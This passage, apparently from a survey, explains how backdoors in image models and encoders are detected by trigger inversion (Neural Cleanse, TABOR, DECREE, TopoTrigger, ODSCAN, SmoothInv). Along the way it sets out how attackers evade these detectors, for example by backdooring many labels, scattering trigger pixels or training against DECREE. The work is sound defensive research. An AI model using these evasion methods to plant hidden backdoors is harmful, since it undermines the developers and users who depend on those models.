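Here β is the share of clean models the defender is willing to flag wrongly, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Their detector compares pairs of labels, but the formula works equally well for one trigger per label. With β at 5%, the formula gives the thresholds below. The middle column shows how often a threshold of 2 would flag a clean model if the norms were independent and normally distributed.

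| Number of labels | Clean models flagged at a threshold of 2 | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | Nearly 100% | 3.94 |

The corrected threshold for ten labels no longer flags the harmless label with norm 45 and index 2.3. But the backdoored face model would be missed, because its index of 3.91 is just below the corrected threshold of 3.94 for its task. That threshold is much stricter than this task needs, since the clean face model's index stayed below 2. The correction accounts for the number of labels but still assumes a normal distribution.

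False alarm rates in practice don't follow the table closely either. Xiang, Xiong and Li set Neural Cleanse to accept 5% false alarms, but it flagged 40% of clean models on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 10% on the traffic signs, which have 43. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 16%. The true rate seems to depend more on the task and the search than on the number of classes, and for CIFAR-10 it is well above the nominal 5%.

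Another approach is to fit a curve to the model's own results. *L-RED* (2020), a detector for faint patterns added to the whole image, takes the reciprocal of each pattern's size, so that the smallest pattern has the largest value, r. It sets that value aside and fits a skewed distribution, G, to the others. If G(r) is the probability that one ordinary label has a value below r, then the probability that at least one of K ordinary labels reaches r is

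p = 1 − G(r)^K.

The defender reports a backdoor if p is below a chosen level such as 0.05. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, still applies nearly the same formula to a different score when there are enough classes to fit a distribution. With fewer classes, it uses a fixed threshold.

Xiang, Xiong and Li also take the reciprocals of the norms before computing the index. In the example with ten norms, this raises the index for the norm of 12 from 6.7 to about 36 and the index for 45 from 2.3 to 3.2, so the harmless label exceeds even the corrected threshold of 2.57. Reciprocals spread out the small norms, so real backdoors stand out more, but so do ordinary labels whose norms happen to be a little low.

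### Why the test compares labels within one model

No fixed cut-off suits all models if a defender flags every trigger with a norm below it. The target label's trigger had a norm of 12 in the digit model and 171 in PubFig, whose pictures are 224 by 224 pixels. A cut-off high enough to catch the backdoor in PubFig would flag every label in the worked example. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, systematically compared norms and found that those for both target and ordinary labels were generally larger on datasets with larger pictures. Among models trained in the same way on the same dataset, a fixed cut-off could separate target labels from ordinary ones fairly well. But to choose it, a defender would need comparable models known to be clean, and could then use one of those instead of the suspect model.

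The model's other labels take the place of these missing reference models. They come from the same training run and the same pictures, and the defender has run the same search on them. This works only if there are enough labels and most have no backdoor.

With two labels, as in a model that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, the test can't work. The median lies halfway between the two norms, and its distance from each is also the MAD, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

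Xiang, Miller and Kesidis therefore judge each label on its own, without using size. They look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify one picture, then check whether it also works on other pictures of the same class. In a clean model it usually doesn't, because each picture needs its own change. In a backdoored model, the trigger works on all of them. For two random pictures, write M for the probability that each one's change works on the other, and N for the probability that neither does. The average share of pictures on which a borrowed change works is then

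½ + ½(M − N).

This measure is above one half exactly when M is greater than N, so one half is a natural threshold for any dataset. Combined with a search like Neural Cleanse's on two-class models, the measure correctly identified the target labels in 103 of 105 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones.

Comparing trigger sizes within one model also fails if every label has a small trigger. Arazzi and Nocera found this with a clean-label attack, which adds a pattern to training pictures but leaves their labels correct. A Neural Cleanse search on the resulting CIFAR-10 models found a trigger of about 30 to 50 pixels for every class, with a success rate of around 96%. The real target ranked sixth of ten by size in one model and ninth in another. None of these triggers is an outlier among the rest, though any of them might look suspicious alone.

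### Models with many backdoored labels

The most direct way to defeat the comparison is to plant backdoors in many labels, each with its own trigger. In the worked example, suppose three more labels have backdoors, so that trigger sizes of 14, 15 and 16 replace 55, 58 and 60. The median is still 62, but the MAD doubles to 10, and the index of the smallest trigger falls from 6.7 to 3.4. If a fifth label also has a backdoor, and its trigger size drops from 61 to 17, the median falls to 40 and the MAD rises to 26. Half of the labels now have backdoors, but the test flags none of them because the index of the smallest trigger is only 0.7.

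In experiments, the test can fail when well under half of the labels have backdoors. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors in increasing numbers of labels and found that detection became very difficult on the traffic signs once more than 8 of the 43 labels had one. The limit was 3 of 10 for the digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

They had assumed that an attacker would avoid planting many backdoors for fear of discovery. But the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could learn a trigger for every label without losing accuracy on clean pictures, so an attacker who knows about the outlier test has good reason to plant more. The face model's triggers, however, became noticeably less reliable once more than about 200 labels had one, well before the test stopped working at 375.

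When every label is a target, no ordinary labels remain for comparison. *MM-BD* describes outlier detection here as ill-posed, meaning that the available data aren't enough to determine the answer. Its example is an all-to-all attack, in which a single trigger makes the model assign each class the label of a different one, such as labeling every digit as the next.

Attacks of this kind also interfere with the search. Xiang, Xiong and Li tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models in which one trigger sent two classes to two different targets. It flagged only 20% of these models, compared with 40% of clean ones, even though the outlier test should be able to handle two targets among ten labels. This is probably because Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends nearly all pictures to a target, while this trigger sends only one class to each. Their own detector searches for a trigger for each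 pair of original and target labels, and groups the pairs whose triggers also work for one another. It then estimates the normal spread from the remaining pairs. It detected 90% of the same backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

The search still works when each backdoored label has its own trigger. On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored label, even when the anomaly index no longer flagged the model. These triggers all had smaller norms than those of the ordinary labels and looked similar to the planted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the synthesized triggers by eye. Small, solid squares for many labels are a good reason to distrust the model, whatever its anomaly index.

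## Why clean models tend to give scattered patterns and backdoored models compact ones

The shortcut argument behind Neural Cleanse limits the size of the smallest trigger but doesn't settle where its pixels will lie. Yet position is what a defender notices first when looking at a synthesized trigger. Pixels packed into one corner look planted, while specks all over the picture look harmless. The reasoning behind this impression rests on four claims:

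1. The search returns a pattern for every label, even in a clean model.
2. In a clean model, the pattern has to add up weak evidence from many pixels, so it spreads over the picture.
3. Training on poisoned data ties the target label strongly to a few pixels.
4. A search that penalizes size finds this tie if it exists.

Some of these claims have better evidence than others. Even taken together, they predict only that a backdoored model will give a small trigger. The trigger will also be compact only if the attacker put its pixels side by side.

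### Every search ends with a pattern

*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search arrives at some solution for any label of a deep network, even when the model is clean. It attributes this to the loss being non-convex, which means that its surface can have many separate dips, and the search ends in one of them. A successful trigger therefore doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

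Non-convexity can make two runs end with different patterns, but the search would return a trigger even without it. The stamping formula allows a mask of 1 on every pixel, which replaces the whole picture with the pattern. If the pattern is a photograph of a yield sign, any decent classifier will label every stamped picture "yield". In the traffic-sign model, this trigger has a norm of 1,024 and a success rate of 100%, and a good search will do at least as well. Every label of every working model therefore has a trigger, whether or not anyone planted one, so a defender can learn something only from the trigger's size and form.

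### Adding up weak evidence

How far the search can shrink a trigger depends on how much each pixel contributes to the label. Suppose a very simple model computes a score for each label by adding up contributions from 1,024 pixels. On a typical picture, the tested label's score is 20 units below that of the label the model assigns. Write cᵢ for the number of units by which a complete change to pixel i closes this gap, and mᵢ for the pixel's mask value. The stamped picture gets the tested label once

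m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + m₁₀₂₄c₁₀₂₄ ≥ 20,

and the search looks for the mask with the smallest sum that achieves this. In such a simple model, one could find the best mask by hand: switch on the pixel with the largest contribution, then the next largest, and stop when the gap closes.

Suppose that in a clean model no pixel adds more than 0.1. The search then needs 200 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, if each adds the full 0.1, and more if any add less. If the contributions range evenly from 0 to 0.1, it needs about 225.

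The objective doesn't favour neighbouring pixels, so the search picks the strongest ones wherever they are. When many are equally strong, the random starting point determines which ones it picks. The resulting pattern looks like static. If the search picks 200 pixels at random from a 32 by 32 grid, each has on average fewer than one direct neighbour among the others.

Variation among real pictures is another reason to expect each pixel to contribute only weakly. Two short strokes may turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 but miss on another 3 written slightly further to the left. The search needs a pattern that works on 99% of the pictures, so it has to use pixels that help a little on almost all of them. This fits the finding by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis that, in a clean model, the smallest change that works on one picture usually fails on others.

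Still, the step from "weak" to "scattered" is less certain than the step from "weak" to "many". The strongest pixels might all lie in the middle, where the sign is. The simple model also leaves out joint effects between adjacent pixels. Image classifiers compute most of their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, so adjacent pixels can have a joint effect that they wouldn't have if they were far apart.

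Guo and colleagues searched for triggers in one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, with no penalty on trigger size. Many of the patterns unrelated to the planted trigger were extremely scattered or very large, as expected from the argument, but some were dense and of moderate size. Clean models therefore tend to give scattered triggers, but some give compact ones.

### What training on poisoned pictures changes

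A poisoned picture of a stop sign still shows the whole sign, but its training label is "speed limit". To bring its output close to that label, the model has to give the white square enough weight to override the rest of the picture, and it has to do this for every other kind of sign too.

In the simple model, suppose training makes each of the 16 corner pixels add 2 units when it is white. Together they add 32, more than the gap of 20, and the other pixels contribute as little as before. The search now needs only ten pixels instead of 200, and those ten are close together because all 16 lie in one 4-by-4 square. The six spare pixels may be one reason some of the squares that Wang and colleagues recovered had holes.

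The tie can be much stronger than this. In *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cut the trigger to a single pixel for seven attacks, allowing accuracy on clean pictures to fall by at most 5 points. Most of the attacks worked about as well as with larger triggers. The success rate was 99.7% for IMC, which optimizes the trigger and the model together, and 77.7% for an attack that uses the reflection of another image as its trigger. In terms of the simple model, one pixel closes a gap of 20 units, which is 200 times what any pixel in the clean model can add.

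Pang and colleagues conclude that backdoored models often have a single-pixel change that works on nearly all pictures, "but not clean models". They measured this only in backdoored models, so the claim about clean models is an inference. It is plausible, because even the improved search by Tao and colleagues needed 39 pixels to make a clean model classify most aeroplanes as dogs. Establishing the difference directly would require feeding pictures with the same trigger to both kinds of model.

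### Sixteen scattered pixels

If we move the simple model's 16 trigger pixels to random positions and change nothing else, each still adds 2 units, so any ten are still enough. The mask norm is still 10, while other labels need about 200, so a test based on size would easily flag the target label. But a defender looking at the pattern would see ten isolated pixels and might well mistake them for the noise of a clean model.

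A trigger can be small without being compact. It is small because each pixel strongly affects the label, but it is compact only if the attacker put the pixels next to each other, which the training algorithm doesn't require.

Scattering the pixels needn't cost the attacker anything. Pang and colleagues compared triggers of nine pixels, either in a regular shape such as a square or at random positions:

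| Attack | Success with a regular shape | Success with random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning with a fixed trigger (BadNets) | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| Trigger designed to activate chosen neurons | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Reflection of another image | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Backdoor built into internal features | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Trigger and model optimized together (IMC) | 100.0% | 94.5% |

The three attacks that had room to improve did so, and the other two got slightly worse. Pang and colleagues suggest that free placement gives an attack more possibilities to optimize over. That can't explain BadNets's gain, the largest, because BadNets uses a fixed trigger instead of optimizing one. Perhaps models detect isolated specks more easily because neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs tend to have similar colours.

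Compactness reflects how attackers usually build triggers, and how researchers build them when they make models to test detectors on. An attacker who wants to put a sticker on a real stop sign needs a compact trigger, but one who can edit image files directly doesn't. A defender who judges by shape alone is therefore assuming something about how the attacker will deliver the trigger.

### Why a gradient search finds the tie

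The search may fail to find a small trigger even when one exists. In the simple model, the search is easy because whitening any one corner pixel closes the gap by 2 units, whatever the other 15 look like. From the first step, the gradient at those pixels is therefore at least twenty times as steep as anywhere else.

Suppose instead that the corner adds 32 units when all 16 pixels are white and nothing otherwise. The planted trigger works as well as before, and the best mask still has a norm of only 16. But as long as several corner pixels are not white, changing any one of them has no special effect, so the gradient does not reflect the corner's importance. The search returns about 200 scattered pixels, just as it would for a clean model.

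Most real backdoors seem to be closer to the first version. Reese and colleagues report an investigation within the TrojAI programme into why gradient-based inversion works. It found that a backdoored model's output often changes little when an input that carries the trigger changes slightly. A trigger with a few missing pixels or somewhat wrong colours therefore still works. This gives the trigger a wide basin on the surface being searched, and the search only has to reach the edge for the gradients to lead it down.

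The programme's researchers also tried to make the link between tolerance and detection precise. They treat the ordinary task and the backdoor task as two probability distributions over inputs and labels, and argue that a backdoor is easier to detect the further apart the two are. Under certain conditions, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ (β / Z) · Pr(B).

B is the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and Pr(B) is the probability of drawing one of them from ordinary data. β measures how much more common these inputs are with the trigger in the backdoor distribution than without it in ordinary data. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Reese and colleagues include in B the inputs on which slight variations of the trigger also work, so a more tolerant trigger has a larger Pr(B). The formula sets only an upper limit, so a backdoor with a very small Pr(B) must lie close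 to the ordinary task, but a tolerant one may lie close to it too.

A backdoored model probably reacts to partial triggers because nothing in its training discourages it from doing so. The poisoned training set contains pictures with the complete trigger and pictures without it, but usually none with half a trigger and the correct label. An attacker can train the model to ignore partial triggers, and Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which only the exact patch works.

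Synthesized triggers are often close to the planted trigger without matching it, which supports the idea of a basin. *UNICORN* (2023), which presents an inversion method for several kinds of trigger, backdoored an ImageNet model with a yellow patch in the upper right corner of the image. The synthesized trigger had the same colour and position as the patch but was not identical to it.

Pang and colleagues measured how closely synthesized triggers matched planted squares of 3 by 3 pixels, which have a norm of 9. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one. For BadNets models, Neural Cleanse returned triggers with an average norm of 4.98 and an overlap of 0.55. For IMC models, the norm was 8.63 and the overlap only 0.13, so the synthesized triggers were small but lay mostly outside the planted square.

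They also tested an attack that behaves much like the all-or-nothing corner. It leaves the original network unchanged and adds a separate module, which overwrites the label when it recognizes the trigger precisely. Neural Cleanse returned a norm of 35.16 with no overlap, and the target label's anomaly index was 0.04.

Even when there is a basin, the search may take a while to reach it. Reese and colleagues plot how the triggers for all labels shrink in two backdoored models. In one, the target label has the smallest trigger after the first round of optimization. In the other, the target label's trigger is still very large after that round and stays larger than those of many other labels until the fifth. A defender who stopped before then would have missed the second backdoor.

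### The same trigger on clean and backdoored encoders

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) makes the direct comparison that the single-pixel experiment lacks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar pictures should get similar embeddings. Encoders can learn from pictures without labels, and developers often download one and train a small classifier on top of it. An attacker can train an encoder to give every picture with the trigger nearly the same embedding as one photograph of, say, a truck. A classifier built on that encoder inherits the backdoor if "truck" is one of its labels.

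Their measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For 1,024 pictures from CIFAR-10, the average similarity between embeddings was as follows:

| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The trigger hardly affects the clean encoder, but in the backdoored one it overrides nearly everything else in the picture. This strongly supports the claim that poisoned training creates an association with the trigger that wasn't there before. It also suggests why the search needs only a small change. Feng and colleagues found that in a backdoored encoder, pictures with the trigger form a dense cluster close to the ordinary pictures. A clean encoder has no such cluster. In the backdoored encoder, the cluster is close enough that a small change can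 move a picture into it.

An encoder has no labels to test one by one, so the detector DECREE searches for the smallest mask that raises the average similarity between stamped pictures above 0.99. It divides the norm of this mask by the largest possible norm, which gives roughly the share of the picture that the trigger replaces, and flags the encoder if this share is below 10%. It needs a fixed threshold because there are no other labels to compare with.

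Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It flagged 330 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the clean ones, with an AUC of 0.998 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). All but two of the clean encoders therefore needed a trigger covering at least a tenth of the picture, while nearly all of the backdoored ones needed less, often much less.

For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, they also varied the size of the planted square:

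| Planted square | Share of the picture | Share for the synthesized trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 4.4% |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 4.9% |

From the first row to the last, the planted square grows about eightfold, but the synthesized trigger grows only about fourfold. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to an encoder learning only part of the trigger. As in the simple model, the search needs only enough of the learned pixels to reach its goal.

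The positions of the synthesized triggers also fit this argument. In Feng and colleagues' examples, the planted trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner. The triggers synthesized from backdoored encoders cluster towards that corner, while those from clean encoders spread over almost the whole picture. But the examples include only one pair of triggers for each of six settings, and DECREE doesn't use position to decide whether an encoder is backdoored. The evidence that backdoored encoders give smaller triggers is much stronger than the evidence that they give more compact ones. The planted triggers in these examples were also all squares, so we can't tell from them what pattern a scattered trigger would produce.

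They also tested whether the size of a synthesized trigger depends on the strength of the tie. They acted as an attacker who knows about DECREE and trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of stamped pictures apart. Giving this aim more weight in training weakened the tie. With no weight, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of pictures, and the synthesized trigger had a share of 5.6%. As they increased the weight, the success rate fell to 93.6%, 69.9% and 31.0%, and the share rose to 8.4%, 14.0% and 27.6%. The attacker can get past the 10% threshold, but doing it this way makes the attack succeed much less often.

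### Three meanings of "noise-like"

A clean model's synthesized trigger is often called noise-like, which can mean that the changed pixels are scattered over the picture, that their colours look random, or that the pattern doesn't resemble anything. A pattern can have any one of these properties without the others, and the argument about weak evidence concerns only where the pixels are.

Even a trigger's position takes some care to judge. Li and colleagues' detector, CEPA, computes a separate change for each picture and adds it to the pixel values. They note that these changes may differ slightly from zero at every pixel. On a backdoored model, the estimated trigger still appeared in the same place as the planted patch. A defender would call this result scattered if they counted every changed pixel, but compact if they gave more weight to the strong changes.

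The search also affects how fragmented a trigger looks. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, a method that favours patterns with fewer separate pieces. In their example, it recovered a more compact trigger from a backdoored model than the same search without this preference. A few loose fragments in a Neural Cleanse result are therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

Random colours in a synthesized trigger are not evidence that the model is clean. To see whether a more random pattern would make the search harder, Wang and colleagues replaced their white square with one in which every pixel had a random colour, and planted it in the digit, traffic-sign, YouTube Face and PubFig models. Neural Cleanse detected all four backdoors. On the traffic signs, it also detected triggers in other shapes, including a triangle and a checkerboard. The size penalty applies only to the mask, so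 it is the same for any colour. In the simple model, a corner pixel adds its 2 units when it has the colour it had in training, whether that was white or purple.

Feng and colleagues found that random colours can even make a backdoor easier to detect. For planted 10-by-10-pixel squares, the synthesized trigger had an average share of 1.6% when the square had a random texture and 3.7% when it was white. Plain green and purple squares came closest to escaping detection, with shares of just over 8%. Each average covers only five encoders, so the exact order may not mean much, but there is no sign that random colours make a trigger harder to detect.

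A synthesized trigger can also look more random than the attacker's, as when inversion reconstructed white squares partly in other colours. A compact patch of randomly coloured pixels is therefore as suspicious as a solid white square.

Whether the pattern resembles anything is even weaker evidence of a backdoor. Planted triggers have included a white square, which depicts nothing, and the flower and bomb stickers that Gu and colleagues used on road signs. Recognizable content can even be evidence against an attack. Reese and colleagues describe natural triggers as strong features that a model has learned from ordinary data and that can make it classify pictures of one class as another. If the synthesized trigger for "deer" looked like antlers, the most likely explanation would be that the model had learned what deer look like.

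## Turning shape into a measurement

The mask norm ignores where the changed pixels lie, so a defender who finds a solid square more suspicious than scattered specks needs another measure. TABOR, the detector by Guo and colleagues, guides its search for triggers with penalties on shape, then uses a score that includes shape to identify which of the resulting triggers are suspicious.

Guo and colleagues considered only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the picture. They argue that a sticker in the middle of a sign could cover something important, such as the number, and affect how a person reads the sign. They also expect real attackers to prefer simple triggers because these work reliably. TABOR's design depends heavily on these assumptions.

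### Four faults and four penalties

Guo and colleagues added the penalties to address faults they saw when they searched a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign classifier without penalties. Some patterns were scattered, some were too large, and some dense ones covered the sign itself. The search also found the planted trigger, but with extra pixels around it. They call any pattern from the clean model a false alarm. A pattern from the backdoored model is an incorrect trigger if it belongs to the wrong label, or if it belongs to the target label but hardly overlaps the planted trigger.

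For each fault, TABOR adds a penalty to the classification loss. As before, m is the mask, Δ the pattern, x a clean picture and yₜ the tested label. The part of the pattern outside the mask is Δ′ = (1 − m)·Δ.

**Overly large triggers.** The first penalty is

R₁ = λ₁·E(m) + λ₂·E(Δ′),

where E adds the L1 norm to the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The first part shrinks the mask, much as in Neural Cleanse. The second removes stray colours outside it. Where the mask is zero, the colours have no effect on the stamped picture, so the classification loss alone would leave them at their random starting values.

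**Scattered triggers.** The second penalty is

R₂ = λ₃·s(m) + λ₄·s(Δ′), with s(m) = Σ(mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ(mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)².

The function s sums the squared differences between each mask value and its neighbours to the right and below. If the mask contains only zeros and ones, s counts the edges between changed and unchanged pixels. A 4 by 4 square in a corner has 8 such edges, since its other two sides lie on the border of the picture. Sixteen isolated pixels away from the border have 64.

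A faint mask can have a low penalty even when its pixels are scattered. For 160 isolated pixels at one-tenth strength, the norm is also 16, but each squared difference is only 0.01, so s is 6.4, which is lower than for a solid square in the corner.

**Triggers that block the object.** The third penalty is

R₃ = λ₅·ℓ(y, f(x·(1 − m))),

where y is the picture's true label. The program blacks out the masked region and checks whether the model still recognizes the sign. Blacking out a corner hardly matters, so the loss stays low. If the mask covers the sign, the model can no longer recognize it and the loss rises.

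**Triggers with superfluous pixels.** The fourth penalty is

R₄ = λ₆·ℓ(yₜ, f(m·Δ)).

R₄ is low if the trigger produces the tested label on an empty background. The idea comes from methods that explain a classifier's decision by finding the smallest set of pixels that still leads to it. In a stamped picture, those pixels should be the trigger. A larger trigger may work just as well on an empty background, so the size penalty has to remove unnecessary pixels.

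The six weights start small. The program raises them when the trigger works often enough and lowers them when it doesn't, as Neural Cleanse does with its single weight.

### A score for the finished trigger

Even with these penalties, the search returns a trigger for every label. TABOR therefore gives each one a score and looks for outliers with the same median-based test as Neural Cleanse. For pictures d pixels wide and high, the score is

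A = log(‖F‖₁ / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃).

F has a 1 for every pixel that the trigger changes, however faintly, and a 0 elsewhere. The first term therefore measures the share of the picture that the trigger changes, and the second measures how scattered the changes are. The other three terms depend on how the model behaves:

- a₁ is the share of stamped pictures that get the tested label.
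- a₂ is the model's accuracy on pictures from which the program has cut out the trigger region.
- a₃ is its accuracy when it sees only the most important pixels of the stamped pictures.

A low score is suspicious. The following examples use natural logarithms, pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and rates of 100%.

| Trigger | Changed pixels | Edges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 4 by 4 square in a corner | 16 | 8 | −9.0 |
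| 16 isolated pixels | 16 | 64 | −6.9 |
| 160 isolated pixels at one-tenth strength | 160 | 640 | −2.3 |
| 200 isolated pixels | 200 | 800 | −1.8 |

The score separates the square from the specks. It also catches the faint smear that gets around R₂, because F doesn't depend on the strength of a change. Sixteen specks would still stand out if the other labels scored around −2, so an attacker can't avoid detection just by scattering a very small trigger.

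Because the score uses logarithms, halving the success rate raises it by 0.69, the same amount as doubling the number of changed pixels or the number of edges.

### TABOR against Neural Cleanse

Guo and colleagues compared the two detectors on traffic signs and on 50 classes from ImageNet. For each dataset they trained 20 backdoored models, with square triggers in two corners and the Firefox logo in the other two. The triggers came in five sizes, from 6 to 14 pixels wide on the traffic signs and from 20 to 100 pixels wide on the larger ImageNet images.

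Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor. It once reported a backdoor but tied it to the wrong label, and it also flagged a clean model. Guo and colleagues report that in every setting TABOR correctly identified whether the model had a backdoor, though it typically also flagged some harmless labels in backdoored models. They list results for only one clean model per dataset, too few to estimate TABOR's false alarm rate.

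They also measured how well the synthesized triggers matched the planted ones. Precision is the share of the synthesized trigger that lies inside the planted one, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the search recovered. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect match. Averaged over the ten models in each group, the F1 scores were:

| Pictures and planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
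|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, square | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Traffic signs, logo | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, square | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, logo | 0.09 | 0.21 |

These averages count a trigger with no overlap as zero. They also use 0.06 instead of the published 0.62 for one Neural Cleanse score, because its precision and recall give 0.06.

TABOR's triggers match better in every group, and much better for squares than for logos. This makes sense, since a square has few edges for its area. Part of a planted trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so detection can succeed even when the F1 score is low.

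Neural Cleanse did poorly here, but Wang and colleagues had used it to detect every white square they planted in traffic-sign models. Its results also look better in Guo and colleagues' other experiments. Both Neural Cleanse and TABOR found the backdoors in larger networks and in a face model attacked by retraining chosen neurons. When two triggers led to the same label, both detectors found only one. After Guo and colleagues retrained the models to ignore that trigger and searched again, TABOR found the second trigger on the traffic signs but not on ImageNet, and Neural Cleanse found it on neither.

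Guo and colleagues chose TABOR's six weights by hand, using different values for the traffic signs and the larger pictures. Small changes to the weights made almost no difference on one traffic-sign model. But the researchers knew what the planted triggers looked like, and a defender has to set the weights without knowing this.

### Preferring one connected region

*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker assumption than TABOR does, that the trigger forms one connected region of any shape, anywhere in the picture. Its method is the TopoTrigger search that Reese and colleagues describe.

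The penalty comes from persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that tracks how the parts of a shape appear and merge. Imagine the mask as a landscape under water, with the mask values as heights. As the water level falls from 1 to 0, each peak appears as an island. When the water uncovers the ridge between two islands, they merge, and the one with the lower peak counts as gone. The penalty is

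L = Σ (birth − death)²,

where birth and death are the water levels at which an island appears and merges. The sum covers every island except the one that lasts longest.

Suppose a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.6, and the lowest point on the ridge between them is 0.1. The second region appears at 0.6 and merges with the first at 0.1, which adds 0.25 to the penalty. To reduce the penalty, the search lowers the second peak and raises the low point of the ridge until the second region either disappears or joins the first. Once only one region remains, the penalty is zero, even if that region is a long thin line. But TABOR's edge count is higher for a line than for a square of the same area.

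Hu and colleagues also change the search's objective to lowering the probability of the picture's original label, and they accept whatever label replaces it instead of testing each label in turn. This saves time but can miss the attacker's target, so they repeat the search three times, with a penalty on triggers that resemble earlier ones.

A small neural network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, classifies each new model using measurements of its synthesized triggers. These include each trigger's size, position and spread, the number and sizes of its separate regions, and how well it changes labels. On four sets of about 1,000 TrojAI models each, this detector had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for Neural Cleanse and 0.50 to 0.71 for TABOR.

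TABOR's assumptions don't suit these models. Sun and Kolter note that the polygon triggers in TrojAI lie on the sign, and TABOR's third penalty discourages triggers that cover the sign. But Neural Cleanse has no such penalty and did about as badly, so the penalty can't fully explain TABOR's poor results.

Further experiments on the fourth set show how much each part of Hu and colleagues' method contributes:

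| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Complete method, 800 labelled models | 0.92 |
| Without the penalty on separate regions | 0.89 |
| With only one candidate trigger | 0.85 |
| Complete search, 25 labelled models | 0.77 |
| Complete search, outlier test instead of labelled models | 0.63 |

The penalty on separate regions seems to help a little. The gain of 0.03 is smaller than the variation between test runs, although a similar gain appeared for each number of labelled models tested. The labelled models help far more. Without them, a search designed to produce compact triggers did only slightly better than Neural Cleanse, which scored 0.58. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that part of their advantage comes from having these models.

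### Searching for polygons in object detectors

An object detector finds several objects in one picture, draws a box around each and labels it. A backdoor in a detector can change an object's label, make an object disappear, add one that isn't there or move a box. The search has to cover where the trigger goes and which boxes it affects. One common detector computes 8,732 candidate boxes for each picture and discards nearly all of them.

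*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues) restricts the search to polygons. It describes the mask with a function that can produce only polygons but still lets gradients adjust their outline. One reason for the restriction is that object detectors mostly process physical scenes, where an attacker can stick a patch on an object but can't easily alter the whole view. The other is that attackers can train a detector to react only to the exact patch, and a search with too much freedom may never get close enough to it.

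ODSCAN first stamps random patches on or near objects and measures how the detector reacts. It keeps the five pairs of original and target classes with the strongest reactions. For each pair, it optimizes a polygon to affect all candidate boxes around the object, then concentrates on the boxes where confidence in the target class is rising. This saves time. Cheng and colleagues report that several existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in one TrojAI round, while ODSCAN took a few minutes.

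On 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 0.94, while six methods adapted from image classification reached 0.61. Those methods weren't designed for boxes, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the polygons.

The polygon's outline doesn't show whether a detector is backdoored, because the search returns a polygon for clean detectors too. Clean detectors have adversarial patches that work on more than half of the pictures. When a backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, ODSCAN often recovers an approximation that works on only 50% to 70% of pictures. A polygon with a success rate of 60% could therefore come from either kind of model, so Cheng and colleagues also use the detector's confidence in the affected boxes to tell them apart.

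A strict assumption about shape can also cause a detector to miss backdoors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that in its experiments ODSCAN judged every model clean. It attributes this to ODSCAN looking for a patch of a single colour, so that the search fails on a chessboard pattern. Running the search for 100 steps instead of 30 didn't help. Some of the attacks also lacked the specific victim or target class that ODSCAN's search requires.

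### Searches that leave the shape free

SmoothInv, the method in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, changes the model being searched and puts no penalty on the trigger's shape. It makes 40 copies of the input, adds different random noise to each and averages the classifier's outputs. If G is this averaged classifier, the method looks for the change p that minimizes

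−log G(x + p)ₜ, subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε.

There is no mask, and ε limits the total strength of the change. The random noise tends to drown out the faint speckles of adversarial examples, so the averaged classifier's gradients point towards stronger features, including the planted trigger.

Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on four backdoored models, using a single clean picture for each search. On the TrojAI model, its triggers worked on 88% of pictures on average, compared with 36% for the same search without the added noise. Triggers from Neural Cleanse, which normally uses many pictures, worked on 12%.

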